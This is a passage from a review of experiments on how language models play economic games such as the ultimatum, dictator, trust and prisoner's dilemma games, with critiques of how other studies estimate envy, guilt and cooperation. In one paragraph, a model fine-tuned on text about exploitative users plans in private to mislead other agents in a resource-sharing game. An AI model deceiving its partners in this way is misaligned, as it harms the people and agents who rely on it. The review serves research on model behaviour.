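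Only the first five models offered more when the other player could refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 looks mostly cautious, since its offer fell by about four-fifths when the other player could not refuse. GPT-5 is harder to classify because its behavior varied with the stakes. With 2,000 rupees at stake, it offered 43% in the ultimatum game and gave 13% in the dictator game, but with 20 rupees at stake it offered 50% and gave 46%.

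The other five models gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, which makes little sense for either a selfish player or a generous one. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models do not understand the strategic difference between the games. The instructions could instead explain the result. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how responders treat low offers, so they included an argument that a responder who wants money should accept any offer and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. The dictator instructions contain only a shorter version of this advice. GPT-4, which gave 49% as a dictator but offered 23% in the ultimatum game, may simply have followed the longer argument. Whether a model gave more as a dictator is therefore weak evidence of whether it thinks strategically.

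The same passage probably explains why the people in India offered only 19%, about half the usual human average of 40%. Polachek and colleagues describe several models as more generous than humans, but they are comparing them with these low offers, and only GPT-5 offered more than the usual 40%. The dictator results are more impressive because GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave away nearly half, even though the models were told to respond as if they were human and that giving the minimum would earn them the most.

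Another result is slight evidence against guilt as the reason for these offers. In half of the trials, the prompt included a statement that the model already had 493 rupees before the game. A player who dislikes being ahead should offer more in that case, at least if the other player has no such savings. Nine of the ten models offered less, whereas prior wealth made no significant difference to people's offers in the original experiment.

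*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports the most recent large set of results, from twelve models that anyone can download. The models' average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60%, and only one was close enough to the human average of 40% to count as a match. In the dictator game, no model matched the human average, which Bin Tareaf puts at 28%.

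Matching the human average is a rather harsh test, however, because about half of human proposers offer exactly half and most of the rest offer less. Seven of the twelve models averaged between 47% and 51%. They had apparently learned the most common human offer but not how much human offers vary. Several of them offered half almost every time, whereas a group of people would include some who offer very little. One might expect this from a model that has learned which offer people usually call fair.

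Bin Tareaf also showed the models a fixed set of offers, from 10% to 50% of the pot. Qwen3-8B accepted all of them. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly all of them, including equal splits, which envy can't explain. Gemma 2 even rejected offers higher than the 22% it offered on average as a proposer.

### Measuring envy and guilt

Ross and colleagues tried to describe this kind of behaviour with the two numbers in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, alpha for aversion to having less than others (envy) and beta for aversion to having more (guilt). They concluded in 2024 that language models generally have more guilt and less envy than people, but their calculation of beta has a serious problem. If they were right, models would have inherited human fairness in an oddly selfless form.

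They set beta equal to 1 minus the share that the model offers in the ultimatum game. A proposer who offers nothing therefore has a beta of 1, the highest possible guilt, and a more generous proposer has a lower beta. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the highest offers of the six models they analysed, 62% on average, so it has the lowest beta, 0.38.

Ross and colleagues credit the method to Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, but the original measured something else. In that experiment, British students chose repeatedly between keeping all of £20, with nothing for the other player, and an equal outcome in which both players received the same amount. The equal amount ranged from £0 to £20 each. Suppose a student is indifferent between keeping the £20 and both players getting £x. Keeping everything has a utility of 20 − 20β, because the student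 is £20 ahead, and the equal outcome has a utility of x. Setting these equal gives:

β = 1 − x/20

A student who would accept £8 for each player instead of £20 for themselves alone gives up £12 of the £20 for equality, so their beta is 0.6. A small x (here £8) means a lot of guilt. Ross and colleagues replaced x/20 with the share offered, but a small share means little guilt.

The comparison with humans also fails when the same rule is applied to both. The average human offer of 40% would give people a beta of 0.60. The six models offered between 46% and 62%, giving them betas of 0.38 to 0.54. By this rule, the models would feel less guilt than people even though they offered more.

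Blanco and colleagues had good reason not to use ultimatum offers. An offer depends on what the proposer expects the responder to accept, and if enough responders insist on half, even a selfish proposer should offer half. This was the case among their students. So the finding that models have more guilt than people has no real support, although the models' offers were generous. The finding about envy is better supported, because Ross and colleagues estimated alpha from the lowest offers that the models usually accepted. Most of the models accepted lower offers than people do, though Llama 2 13B rejected everything.

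### The Gemma estimates

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found the same reversal in Gemma-7B, a small Google model. They ran the ultimatum game with pots of 2 to 10 units and whole-number offers only. They estimated an alpha of 0.454 and a beta of 0.542, and described Gemma as accepting any positive offer.

The alpha does not fit that description. A responder rejects any share below the threshold derived earlier, α / (1 + 2α), which for an alpha of 0.454 is 0.454 / 1.908, or about 24%. Gemma should therefore reject 2 units out of 10 and accept 3. To accept 1 out of 10, the smallest possible offer, it would need an alpha of at most 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, and it might have no envy at all.

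The small pots may have caused the discrepancy. Accepting 1 unit out of 4 is compatible with an alpha as high as 0.5, and accepting 1 out of 2 gives no information about envy because the split is equal. An estimate that combines all the pots could therefore be well above what the largest pot allows.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 human estimates from 40 articles and found an average alpha of 0.467 and an average beta of 0.331. If Gemma's alpha is 0.454, its aversion to being behind is about as strong as the average person's, but if it accepts any positive offer, that aversion is much weaker. Corazzini and colleagues call 0.454 low because they compare it with a human range of 0.6 to 1.0, taken from Fehr and Schmidt's original paper.

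The beta of 0.542 probably comes from the same faulty rule, since it equals 1 minus 0.458. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female names, Gemma's offers averaged 46% to 48%. Taken at face value, a beta of 0.542 predicts that Gemma would share equally as a dictator but free-ride in the public goods game. Corazzini and colleagues tested neither prediction.

Some people also mind being ahead more than being behind, so even a correctly measured reversal would not set models apart from people. Among the 61 students whom Blanco and colleagues analysed, 23 had a beta (dislike of being ahead) larger than their alpha (dislike of being behind). Nunnari and Pozzi found that alpha was larger than beta in only 57 of the 140 pairs of human estimates, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

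The formula is also better at describing groups than individuals. It predicts that anyone with a beta above 0.5 will offer half in the ultimatum game, but only 18 of the 33 students with a beta that high did so, as did 11 of the 26 with a lower beta. Because alpha and beta predict little about what a single person will do in another game, researchers should be cautious about characterising a language model by two numbers from one game.

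### Why some models offer more than half

Only two of the 61 students offered more than half, so a model that offers 60% or 70% on average is not copying ordinary human fairness. Neither a norm of equal sharing nor an aversion to inequality explains such offers. Once the shares are equal, giving another dollar leaves the giver a dollar poorer and two dollars further behind the recipient. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, giving that dollar is worthwhile only if alpha, which measures dislike of having less than the other person, is below −0.5. That describes someone who strongly prefers to have less.

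Araujo and Uhlig read the explanations that came with the offers and found that most were about avoiding rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a user facing an AI to keep $1 and offer $9, because this would make the user more likely to get something. Mistral also demanded nearly half when it was the responder, so its high offers at least fit a belief that responders are demanding. The larger Llama's offers don't fit that belief, because it was willing to accept about 2% of $10 from another AI but offered another AI about 92%. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer.

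The wording of the question may have contributed. The prompt describes the whole $10 as money "to distribute" between the players, but in the required answer format, "distribute" means only the other player's share. A model could easily enter the full $10 by mistake. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt for advising a user has the same ambiguity and the larger Llama recommended only about 20% there.

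Deference to humans may also explain part of some models' generosity. Four of the six models offered more to a human than to an AI, and the DeepSeek model offered 27 percentage points more on average. But Gemma offered humans about 24 points less, and deference does not explain why the larger Llama gave away nearly everything when no human was involved.

Araujo and Uhlig think the most likely cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer. An assistant that has learned to be agreeable might well try to please the other player. This would fit the larger Llama well, because it tried to keep money for the user when it had one and gave the money to the only other player when it didn't. The two most generous models, the smaller Llama and Mistral, fit less well, because they recommended offers well above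 half even to their own users, which favored the opponent over the person asking for advice.

The experiment can't show whether post-training is responsible, because Araujo and Uhlig did not test the same models before post-training. It also wouldn't be surprising if a model were careless with money it can't spend.

Offers above half have come mostly from small or older models. Besides Mistral 7B and the smaller Llama, these models include GPT-3.5 Turbo (62%) and Llama 2 13B (56%) in the experiments by Ross and colleagues, and Qwen2.5-7B (60%) in Bin Tareaf's. The larger Llama is the main exception. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models all offered less than half on average, although Polachek and colleagues' instructions pushed them towards low offers.

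*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (October 2026) also found little generosity in some newer models, though in a different kind of game. Two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking 75% of a shared resource, which leaves 25% for the other. GPT-5.4-Nano, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B took the larger share on most of their turns. GPT-5.1 always passed when the resource would be split equally if neither player took the larger share. When both players would instead get nothing, it did not become much more likely to take the larger share until the second half of the game.

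The study suggests that one possible reason the two OpenAI models differ is that the company had corrected for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to please people too readily. That would support the idea that earlier generosity came from training to be agreeable. But GPT-5.4-Nano is small as well as newer, so its size might be the reason instead. A player might also take the larger share early because it expects the other player to do so next, which makes this a less direct test of generosity than the dictator game. None of these experiments includes a model released since the middle of 2026.

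## Trust, reciprocity and cooperation in repeated games

Cooperation can increase a player's own earnings when the same two players meet repeatedly, so if a model cooperates in most of ten rounds, its cooperation may reflect generosity or a strategy for earning more. To tell the difference, researchers look at how a model responds to its partner's last move and what it does when no more rounds will follow.

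### Early models

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that cooperated at random, at rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated when the opponent's rate was below 40%, but it switched quickly to cooperating once that rate passed 60% or 70%. GPT-3.5 switched more gradually. Llama 3 cooperated in under 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it nearly always did too.

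Fontana and colleagues concluded that the models were at least as cooperative as the typical person. They took their human figures from earlier experiments in which people played each other, so the comparison is loose. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting if the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but drifted back to full cooperation after about 50 rounds if the prompt contained the whole history of the game. Trouble with the long prompt probably caused this drift, though researchers who run long games could mistake it for extraordinary forgiveness.

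GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was much less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired it with an opponent that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection, and changing the wording and labels made little difference.

This might be a grudge, but defecting also earned GPT-4 more points, 10 a round instead of 8 against an opponent that cooperates regardless. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, which looks like exploitation. But when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. A purely selfish player would have no reason to care whether the defection was a mistake, whereas people are known to be more forgiving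 when it was.

GPT-4 was also bad at taking turns. Akata and colleagues tested this with the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which a couple must choose between football and ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. People often solve this by alternating. Against an opponent programmed to alternate, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half of the rounds. It earned 50 points over ten rounds, compared with the 85 it would have earned by taking turns.

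Selfishness does not explain GPT-4's choice, because it lost GPT-4 35 points. GPT-4 also correctly predicted the opponent's moves from round five onwards, so it had not missed the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to make this prediction before each choice, it started taking turns. The same prompt improved coordination in an experiment with 195 people. GPT-4 seems to have been able to predict the opponent's moves without using those predictions to choose its own. Other choices in games that look like character traits may have a similar explanation.

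### Four profiles among 25 models

Affonso tested 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games. Their success rates in coordination games ranged from 62% to 85%. Their cooperation rates varied more widely, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's largest at the time. The cooperation rates pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games.

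Affonso then measured how often a model cooperates right after its partner has cooperated and right after its partner has defected. Affonso describes four profiles based on these two rates, and the table gives one example of each.

| Profile | Example | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Cooperates overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 71.5% |
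| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 56.2% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 19.9% |

Several models fall in between. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reciprocated weakly, cooperating 51% of the time after its partner cooperated and 23% of the time after its partner defected.

The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is doubtful. Affonso compares Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, and the Gemini models to grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a single defection. Both strategies defect in the round after a partner defects, so the rate of cooperation in that round can't distinguish them. They differ only when a partner defects and then goes back to cooperating, as Akata's opponent did. The counts are also small,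 with Claude Opus 4.6 cooperating in about 8 of the 179 rounds that followed a defection and Gemini 3 Pro in about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 1.5% of such rounds, less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso can't say whether this comes from its training text or from post-training. Pooling the ten games might also have contributed, because one of them, the El Farol bar problem, rewards players for doing the opposite of what most others do. The model is hard to sum up with a single trait, because it cooperated in only a fifth of rounds but scored 0.59 on a trust index from 0 to 1, where the highest score was 0.66. It is also the larger Llama that gave another AI about 92% of $10 in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game.

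The other 24 models all cooperated more after their partner had cooperated, though for GPT-5 Nano the difference was tiny. This is the clearest similarity to people, who also tend to use strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger in repeated games. Models may even respond to their partners more strongly than people do. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) paired three older models with scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative, and compared the results with those from a similar experiment on people. After they set aside the experiment's other factors, the partner's strategy accounted for 96% of the remaining variation in cooperation for Claude 3.5, 72% for GPT-4o and 32% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 18% for people. Part of this difference is expected because repeated runs of one model vary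 less than a group of different people.

### The last round

A partner can't respond to what a player does in the last round, so cooperating then brings no later reward. Game theory predicts that selfish players who know when the game will end will not cooperate in any round, even the first.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players defect in round ten because no round follows it. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they defect then too, since cooperating can't win the partner's cooperation in round ten. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. The players end up with 10 points each, although they could have had 30 each by always cooperating. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

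This argument works only if both players are selfish and each is sure that the other will reason in the same way. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt can change the result. If the partner might be playing tit-for-tat, a selfish player can gain by building a reputation for cooperating and defecting only near the end. People do something like this. In the experiments Affonso cites, their cooperation typically falls to between 10% and 20% in the last round.

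Affonso told the models the number of the current round and the total. The table gives cooperation rates for a selection of them.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
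| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Both Gemini models defected in every final round, as a selfish player should against a partner who plays tit-for-tat. The words in Gemini's written reasoning also changed, from "trust" and "reputation" in the earlier rounds to "defect" in round ten.

Three of the four large Claude models cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round (roughly 41 of 72 games for Claude Opus 4.6). Opus 4.6's rate was almost the same in round nine, so it probably kept cooperating with partners that had cooperated and defecting against the rest. The comparison with people's 10% to 20% is somewhat unfair, because the Claude models played against programmed strategies. A programmed tit-for-tat partner never defects first, whereas a human partner may well have started defecting before the last round.

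Affonso suggests that these Claude models treat cooperation as a terminal value, but acknowledges that they may just not have applied backward induction. The second explanation is a little odd for round ten, the last round, because a player there doesn't need to reason backward and only has to notice that no round follows. Still, a model can overlook this, and Affonso reports no check of whether the models knew which choice would earn them more in that round.

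Even if the motive is terminal, the model gives up little by acting on it. A player who cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner in the last round forgoes 2 points out of a possible 32. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, any player with a guilt weight above 0.4 would cooperate. The result therefore doesn't show whether the same model would cooperate if it had to give up many more points.

To test whether models understood the payoffs, De Melo and colleagues used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did not reliably cooperate in this game, so their choices in the prisoner's dilemma are somewhat harder to interpret. The newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the harmony game, but in the last of 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, their behavior still ranged from continued cooperation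 to systematic defection. Confusion about the payoffs is therefore unlikely to explain the differences among the newer models.

Other experiments give more reason for caution about calling last-round cooperation a motive. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of DeepSeek-V3 players with selfish personalities exchanged messages during ten-round games. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated at least 88% of the time when the messages consisted of numbers, but 18% of the time when they could write in ordinary language. The ordinary-language rate fell to 10% in the stag hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate, so selfishness doesn't explain the drop. A stable concern for the partner should not depend so much on the form of the messages.

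The test also requires the players to know that the game is about to end. Models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cooperated about 89% to 95% of the time throughout a 15-round game. An early version of the paper compared this with the prediction from backward induction, but nobody had told the models how long the game would last, and a selfish player who thinks the game may well continue has good reason to cooperate. A later version corrected the mistake.

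A player who cooperates only for gain should cooperate more when another round is likely. People do cooperate much more in that case, but the chance of another round made no difference to how much models cooperated in the repeated games of *CoopEval* (2026), and Akata and colleagues found the same for GPT-4. The models may be cooperating, or refusing to, for reasons other than calculated gain, or they may just be ignoring the probability they were given.

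A third possibility is that models cooperate because they miscalculate their own payoffs. In a tournament reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), a Gemini model explained its opening cooperation entirely in terms of its own score. It reasoned that a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, which made cooperation worthwhile. Such a match actually lasts 1.33 rounds on average. Against a partner who answers any defection by defecting from then on, cooperating throughout earns 4 points on average and defecting throughout earns 5.33. If the match did last four rounds on average, cooperating would earn 12 and defecting 8.

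### Makers and generations

Affonso concludes that a model's developer is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation. This is hard to establish from the experiment because it tested cheaper and larger models differently. The 16 cheaper models played against each other, copies of themselves and programmed strategies, with five trials for each pairing. The nine larger models played only against programmed strategies, with one trial each. The four most cooperative Claude models were all among the larger models, while both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the cheaper ones.

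A reciprocator's cooperation rate depends on how often its partners cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds it had to respond to, and Claude Haiku 4.5's partners in 50%. From the second round on, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Haiku had responded to each move the same way but had met partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time. So partners may account for a little under half of the gap that Affonso attributes to model size. This estimate is rough because some of the partners were themselves responding to Opus's cooperation.

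Comparing models within each group is fairer. Among the nine larger models, the four Claude models cooperated most, 69% to 72% of the time, followed by Gemini 3 Pro (56%), GPT-4.1 (54%), GPT-5.4 (48%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (36%) and GPT-5.3 (23%). Among the cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (40%) cooperated less than Gemini 3 Flash (57%), GPT-4o Mini (50%) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash (49%). The maker clearly matters for the large Claude models, but the OpenAI models alone cover most of the range from 1.5% to 71.5%.

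Cooperation also changed a lot between model generations. Affonso reports that it fell from 50.3% to 1.5% at OpenAI, but this compares a "Mini" model with a later, smaller "Nano" model. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell steeply, from 50% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-4.1 and 6% for GPT-5. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% to 29% and then 57%. All of these models were in the cheaper group and so faced the same range of opponents.

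The larger models follow neither trend. OpenAI's fell from 54% with GPT-4.1 to 23% with GPT-5.3, then rose to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's fell from 56% with Gemini 3 Pro to 36% with 3.1 Pro. These figures are imprecise because each model played so few games, but they are enough to rule out that OpenAI's models are becoming steadily more selfish and Google's steadily kinder.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each round. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten. It then played roughly tit-for-tat, but it punished defection for longer than people usually do. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

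With those payoffs and that chance of continuing, cooperating also earns more points. Two steady cooperators would expect 150 points each, while a player who defected from the start against a partner who then never cooperated again would expect 105. GPT-5.2's cooperation is therefore compatible with self-interest. It does show that a newer OpenAI model can be an excellent partner, which GPT-5 Nano's results would not have suggested.

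The ranking of different companies' models also changes between experiments. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, summarises a tournament by Vallinder and Hughes in which an older Claude cooperated most, followed by Gemini and then GPT. Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive. In Zúñiga Bolívar's own experiment, four newer models wrote complete strategies in advance, and the strategies then competed for places in a small simulated population. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies did best, taking over the population in up to 70% of runs.

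These takeovers are weak evidence of what the models prefer, because Zúñiga Bolívar asked each model for a set number of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. They mostly measure how well a model can write each type. The neutral strategies better show what a model does by default. With the plainest prompt, the neutral strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two Gemini models almost always cooperated with one another, and those written by GPT-5.4 Mini did so 88% of the time. Models from different companies therefore hardly differ on this measure, at least in matches of 1,000 rounds.

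These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the persona-inheritance account, in which a model's motives follow directly from human writing. Developers' training texts overlap heavily because they all draw on the public web, yet some models almost never cooperate and others cooperate most of the time. Cooperation rates can also differ by more than 40 percentage points between generations of one developer's models. The training text may well change between generations, but human nature as described on the web surely does not change that much. Something else must help set the level of cooperation, and post-training is the obvious candidate. Reciprocating cooperation is far more widespread among models, as one would expect if they had learned it from human text, but tit-for-tat is also a sensible way to earn points and a famous strategy in the literature.

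### What models expect of other people

In the trust game, how much a sender should pass depends on how much the receiver is likely to return. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured how much 20 models expect the receiver to return. They showed a model the results of five past exchanges and asked what share of the money the receiver would return in a new one. They then generated five new exchanges from the model's answer and repeated the question with those. After about 20 repetitions, the answers no longer depended on the initial exchanges and reflected the model's own starting assumption about how trustworthy people are.

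Human receivers return about 37% on average. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. The predictions of some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, had two separate peaks, as if people were either fair or selfish.

These are predictions about someone else, and even a selfish player can predict generosity, so Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the receiver. The amounts predicted from its starting assumption had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts it returned. The correlation was also 0.82 when they used the human distribution, and 0.79 when they assumed nothing about how trustworthy people are. The check therefore gives only slight evidence that GPT-4.1 acts on its own view of other people.

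GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on how the sender was described. It predicted that a receiver would return about 18% to a sender who was neither warm nor competent, 20% to one who was competent but cold, 35% to one who was warm but not competent, and 45% to one who was both. People also tend to give more weight to warmth than to competence when they judge others, so the model seems to have learned a human stereotype along with the human average.

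Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, provide more direct evidence that such expectations come from text. They generated thousands of articles, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI chatbots, in versions that covered the same tasks. One version described most users as trying to help others, and another described most as exploiting them. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, on each version.

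The copy that had read about exploitative users expected less money back in the trust game, and sent less, than the copy that had read about helpful users. After ten exchanges in which the other player had returned very little, the first copy sent a person 8 cents out of $10, while the second sent about $4.30. The first copy sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so its distrust was aimed at people rather than at risk in general.

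The effect carried over to a game in which five AI agents shared a resource that would run out if they took too much. When one of the five was a distrustful copy, all 15 groups used up the resource before the end of the simulated year. When a copy that had read about helpful users took its place, 14 of 15 groups made the resource last. The distrustful copy also planned in private to mislead the others from the first month.

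Kumar and colleagues obtained similar results for trust with a second model, OLMo, though it did not reproduce every detail. Their documents described how users behave, and the results remained similar when they removed most descriptions of how AI assistants behave. So reading that users behave badly can be enough to make a model a worse partner. The change in the trust game may reflect a change in belief rather than in motive, since even a generous player would send little to someone who is likely to keep it all. A dictator game should help distinguish the two, because the recipient cannot send anything back. In that game, the copies that had read about helpful users gave more on average to a chatbot user, but the amounts given by the distrustful copies varied considerably between training runs.

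## Punishment, envy and spite

Players in these games can also give up money to make someone else worse off. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 might be enforcing a norm of fair sharing, might envy the proposer's extra $6, or might want the proposer to lose $8 out of spite. The rejection looks the same in each case, but these motives lead to different behaviour in other situations. An envious player has no reason to harm someone who has less money, and a player enforcing a norm has no reason to harm someone who behaved well, but a spiteful player might harm either.

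A clear case of spite in a language model would also be evidence for the persona-inheritance account, since a system that seeks power only as a means to other goals gains nothing by giving up resources to hurt someone who isn't in its way.

### How people punish

About half of human responders in the ultimatum game reject offers below 30% of the money, according to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017). In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder whose minimum acceptable offer is 30% has an alpha, or weight on envy, of 0.75. This value assumes that responders reject offers only out of envy, which the game can't establish.

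Economists try to separate envy from norm enforcement by letting a bystander decide whether to punish. In the third-party punishment game, a dictator divides money with a recipient, and a third player can pay to take money away from the dictator. Researchers ran this game in 15 small-scale societies. Some people in every society paid to punish, and punishment became rarer as dictators gave more. People usually punish more when they are the victims. Bystanders may also benefit from punishing, because people trust punishers more, and bystanders punish more when others are watching.

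Perc and colleagues distinguish punishment, which targets a wrongdoer, from spite, which targets a competitor. The public goods game shows why the target matters. If four players with 20 tokens each contribute 14, 11, 10 and 8 tokens under the rules described earlier, the pot of 43 tokens pays 17.2 to each player. The player who gave 8 finishes with 29.2 tokens, the one who gave 10 with 27.2, and the one who gave 14 with 23.2. If players can then pay to reduce each other's earnings, the player who gave 10 might punish the one who gave 8, either to enforce a norm or out of envy. Neither motive would explain punishing the player who gave 14, who contributed the most and has the fewest tokens.

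Some people punish players who cooperate, which economists call antisocial punishment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared it across 16 societies in 2008 and found it was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. It can stop punishment from raising contributions, because contributing no longer protects players from being punished. Antisocial punishment is not always spite, since free riders may be retaliating against cooperators who punished them earlier.

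### Low offers to language models

As responders, the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested ranged from accepting practically anything to demanding nearly half.

*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* estimates envy and guilt more carefully for one model, GPT-4o, using its choices in ultimatum games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. GPT-4o's envy (alpha) was 0.18, close to the 0.16 of people who had played the same games, but its guilt (beta) was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. Ross and colleagues had earlier claimed that models show more guilt than people, but their calculation was faulty. The new estimate is better evidence for that claim, at least for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, so a formula that weighs payoffs may not describe them well.

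*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) also estimated that models dislike inequality more than people do. But the models moved towards maximising their own payoff when the prompt hid the social side of the game.

A person with an alpha of 0.16 would reject only offers below about 12%, but many people reject offers of 25%. This gap may exist partly because the two figures come from different groups of people. Anger at the proposer may also explain part of it, and an estimate from ultimatum games alone would count that anger as envy.

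Emotion also affects models' rejections. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected unfair offers more often when the researchers steered them towards sadness or disgust, and people who feel these emotions do the same. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from their training text, because the ultimatum game and the effects of emotion on it are widely studied. A model that rejects a low offer may therefore be reproducing a well-known result about people.

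### When harming another player is spite

A choice among four options can distinguish envy from spite better than a rejected offer can. The table shows each option's payoffs and its utility under Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

| Option | Own points | Other player's points | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 5 − 2α |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 − 3β |
| C | 2 | −2 | 2 − 4β |
| D | −1 | −6 | −1 − 5β |

A player who picks B over A gives up one point and costs the other player six. This looks hostile, but it requires only a dislike of being behind. B is better when 4 − 3β is greater than 5 − 2α, which rearranges to:

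α > (1 + 3β) / 2

A player without guilt needs an alpha above 0.5 to turn down A. A player with the average human beta of 0.331 needs an alpha of about 1. That is roughly twice the human average, so the average person should take A.

Envy can't explain a choice of C or D over B, because the player is already ahead with B. C is better than B only if 2 − 4β is greater than 4 − 3β, which requires a beta below −2. D is better than B only if beta is below −2.5, and better than C only if it is below −3. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out negative values altogether, as does *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), which also writes the utility of a player who is ahead in a more revealing form:

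U = (1 − β)x + βy

With a beta of −2, this becomes 3x − 2y, so the player values three points lost by the other player as much as two points gained, which is the trade between B and C. A player who chooses C must therefore put a positive value on the other player's loss. The choice doesn't show whether the player wants the loss itself or the bigger lead that comes with it, since C provides both.

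### Eight models and a rival

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave these four options to eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. After each model picked an option, they told it that it was ahead of or behind another model, by a small or large margin, and let it change its choice. They then told it which option the other model had supposedly picked and let it change its choice again. They repeated this with two other payoff tables, running 896 conversations per table.

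Each cell below gives the model's own points, the other model's points and, in brackets, the resulting lead.

| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 9 (−4) |
| B | 4, 2 (+2) | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
| C | 1, −1 (+2) | 2, −2 (+4) | 1, −2 (+3) |
| D | −3, −5 (+2) | −1, −6 (+5) | −3, −4 (+1) |

The tables do not match their descriptions. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say that earning more increases the lead in the increasing-gap table, but the lead shrinks with every step from D up to A. They say that earning more reduces the lead in the decreasing-gap table, but moving from D to B raises the model's own points from −3 to 4 and its lead from 1 to 3. In the constant-gap table, only three of the four options have the same gap.

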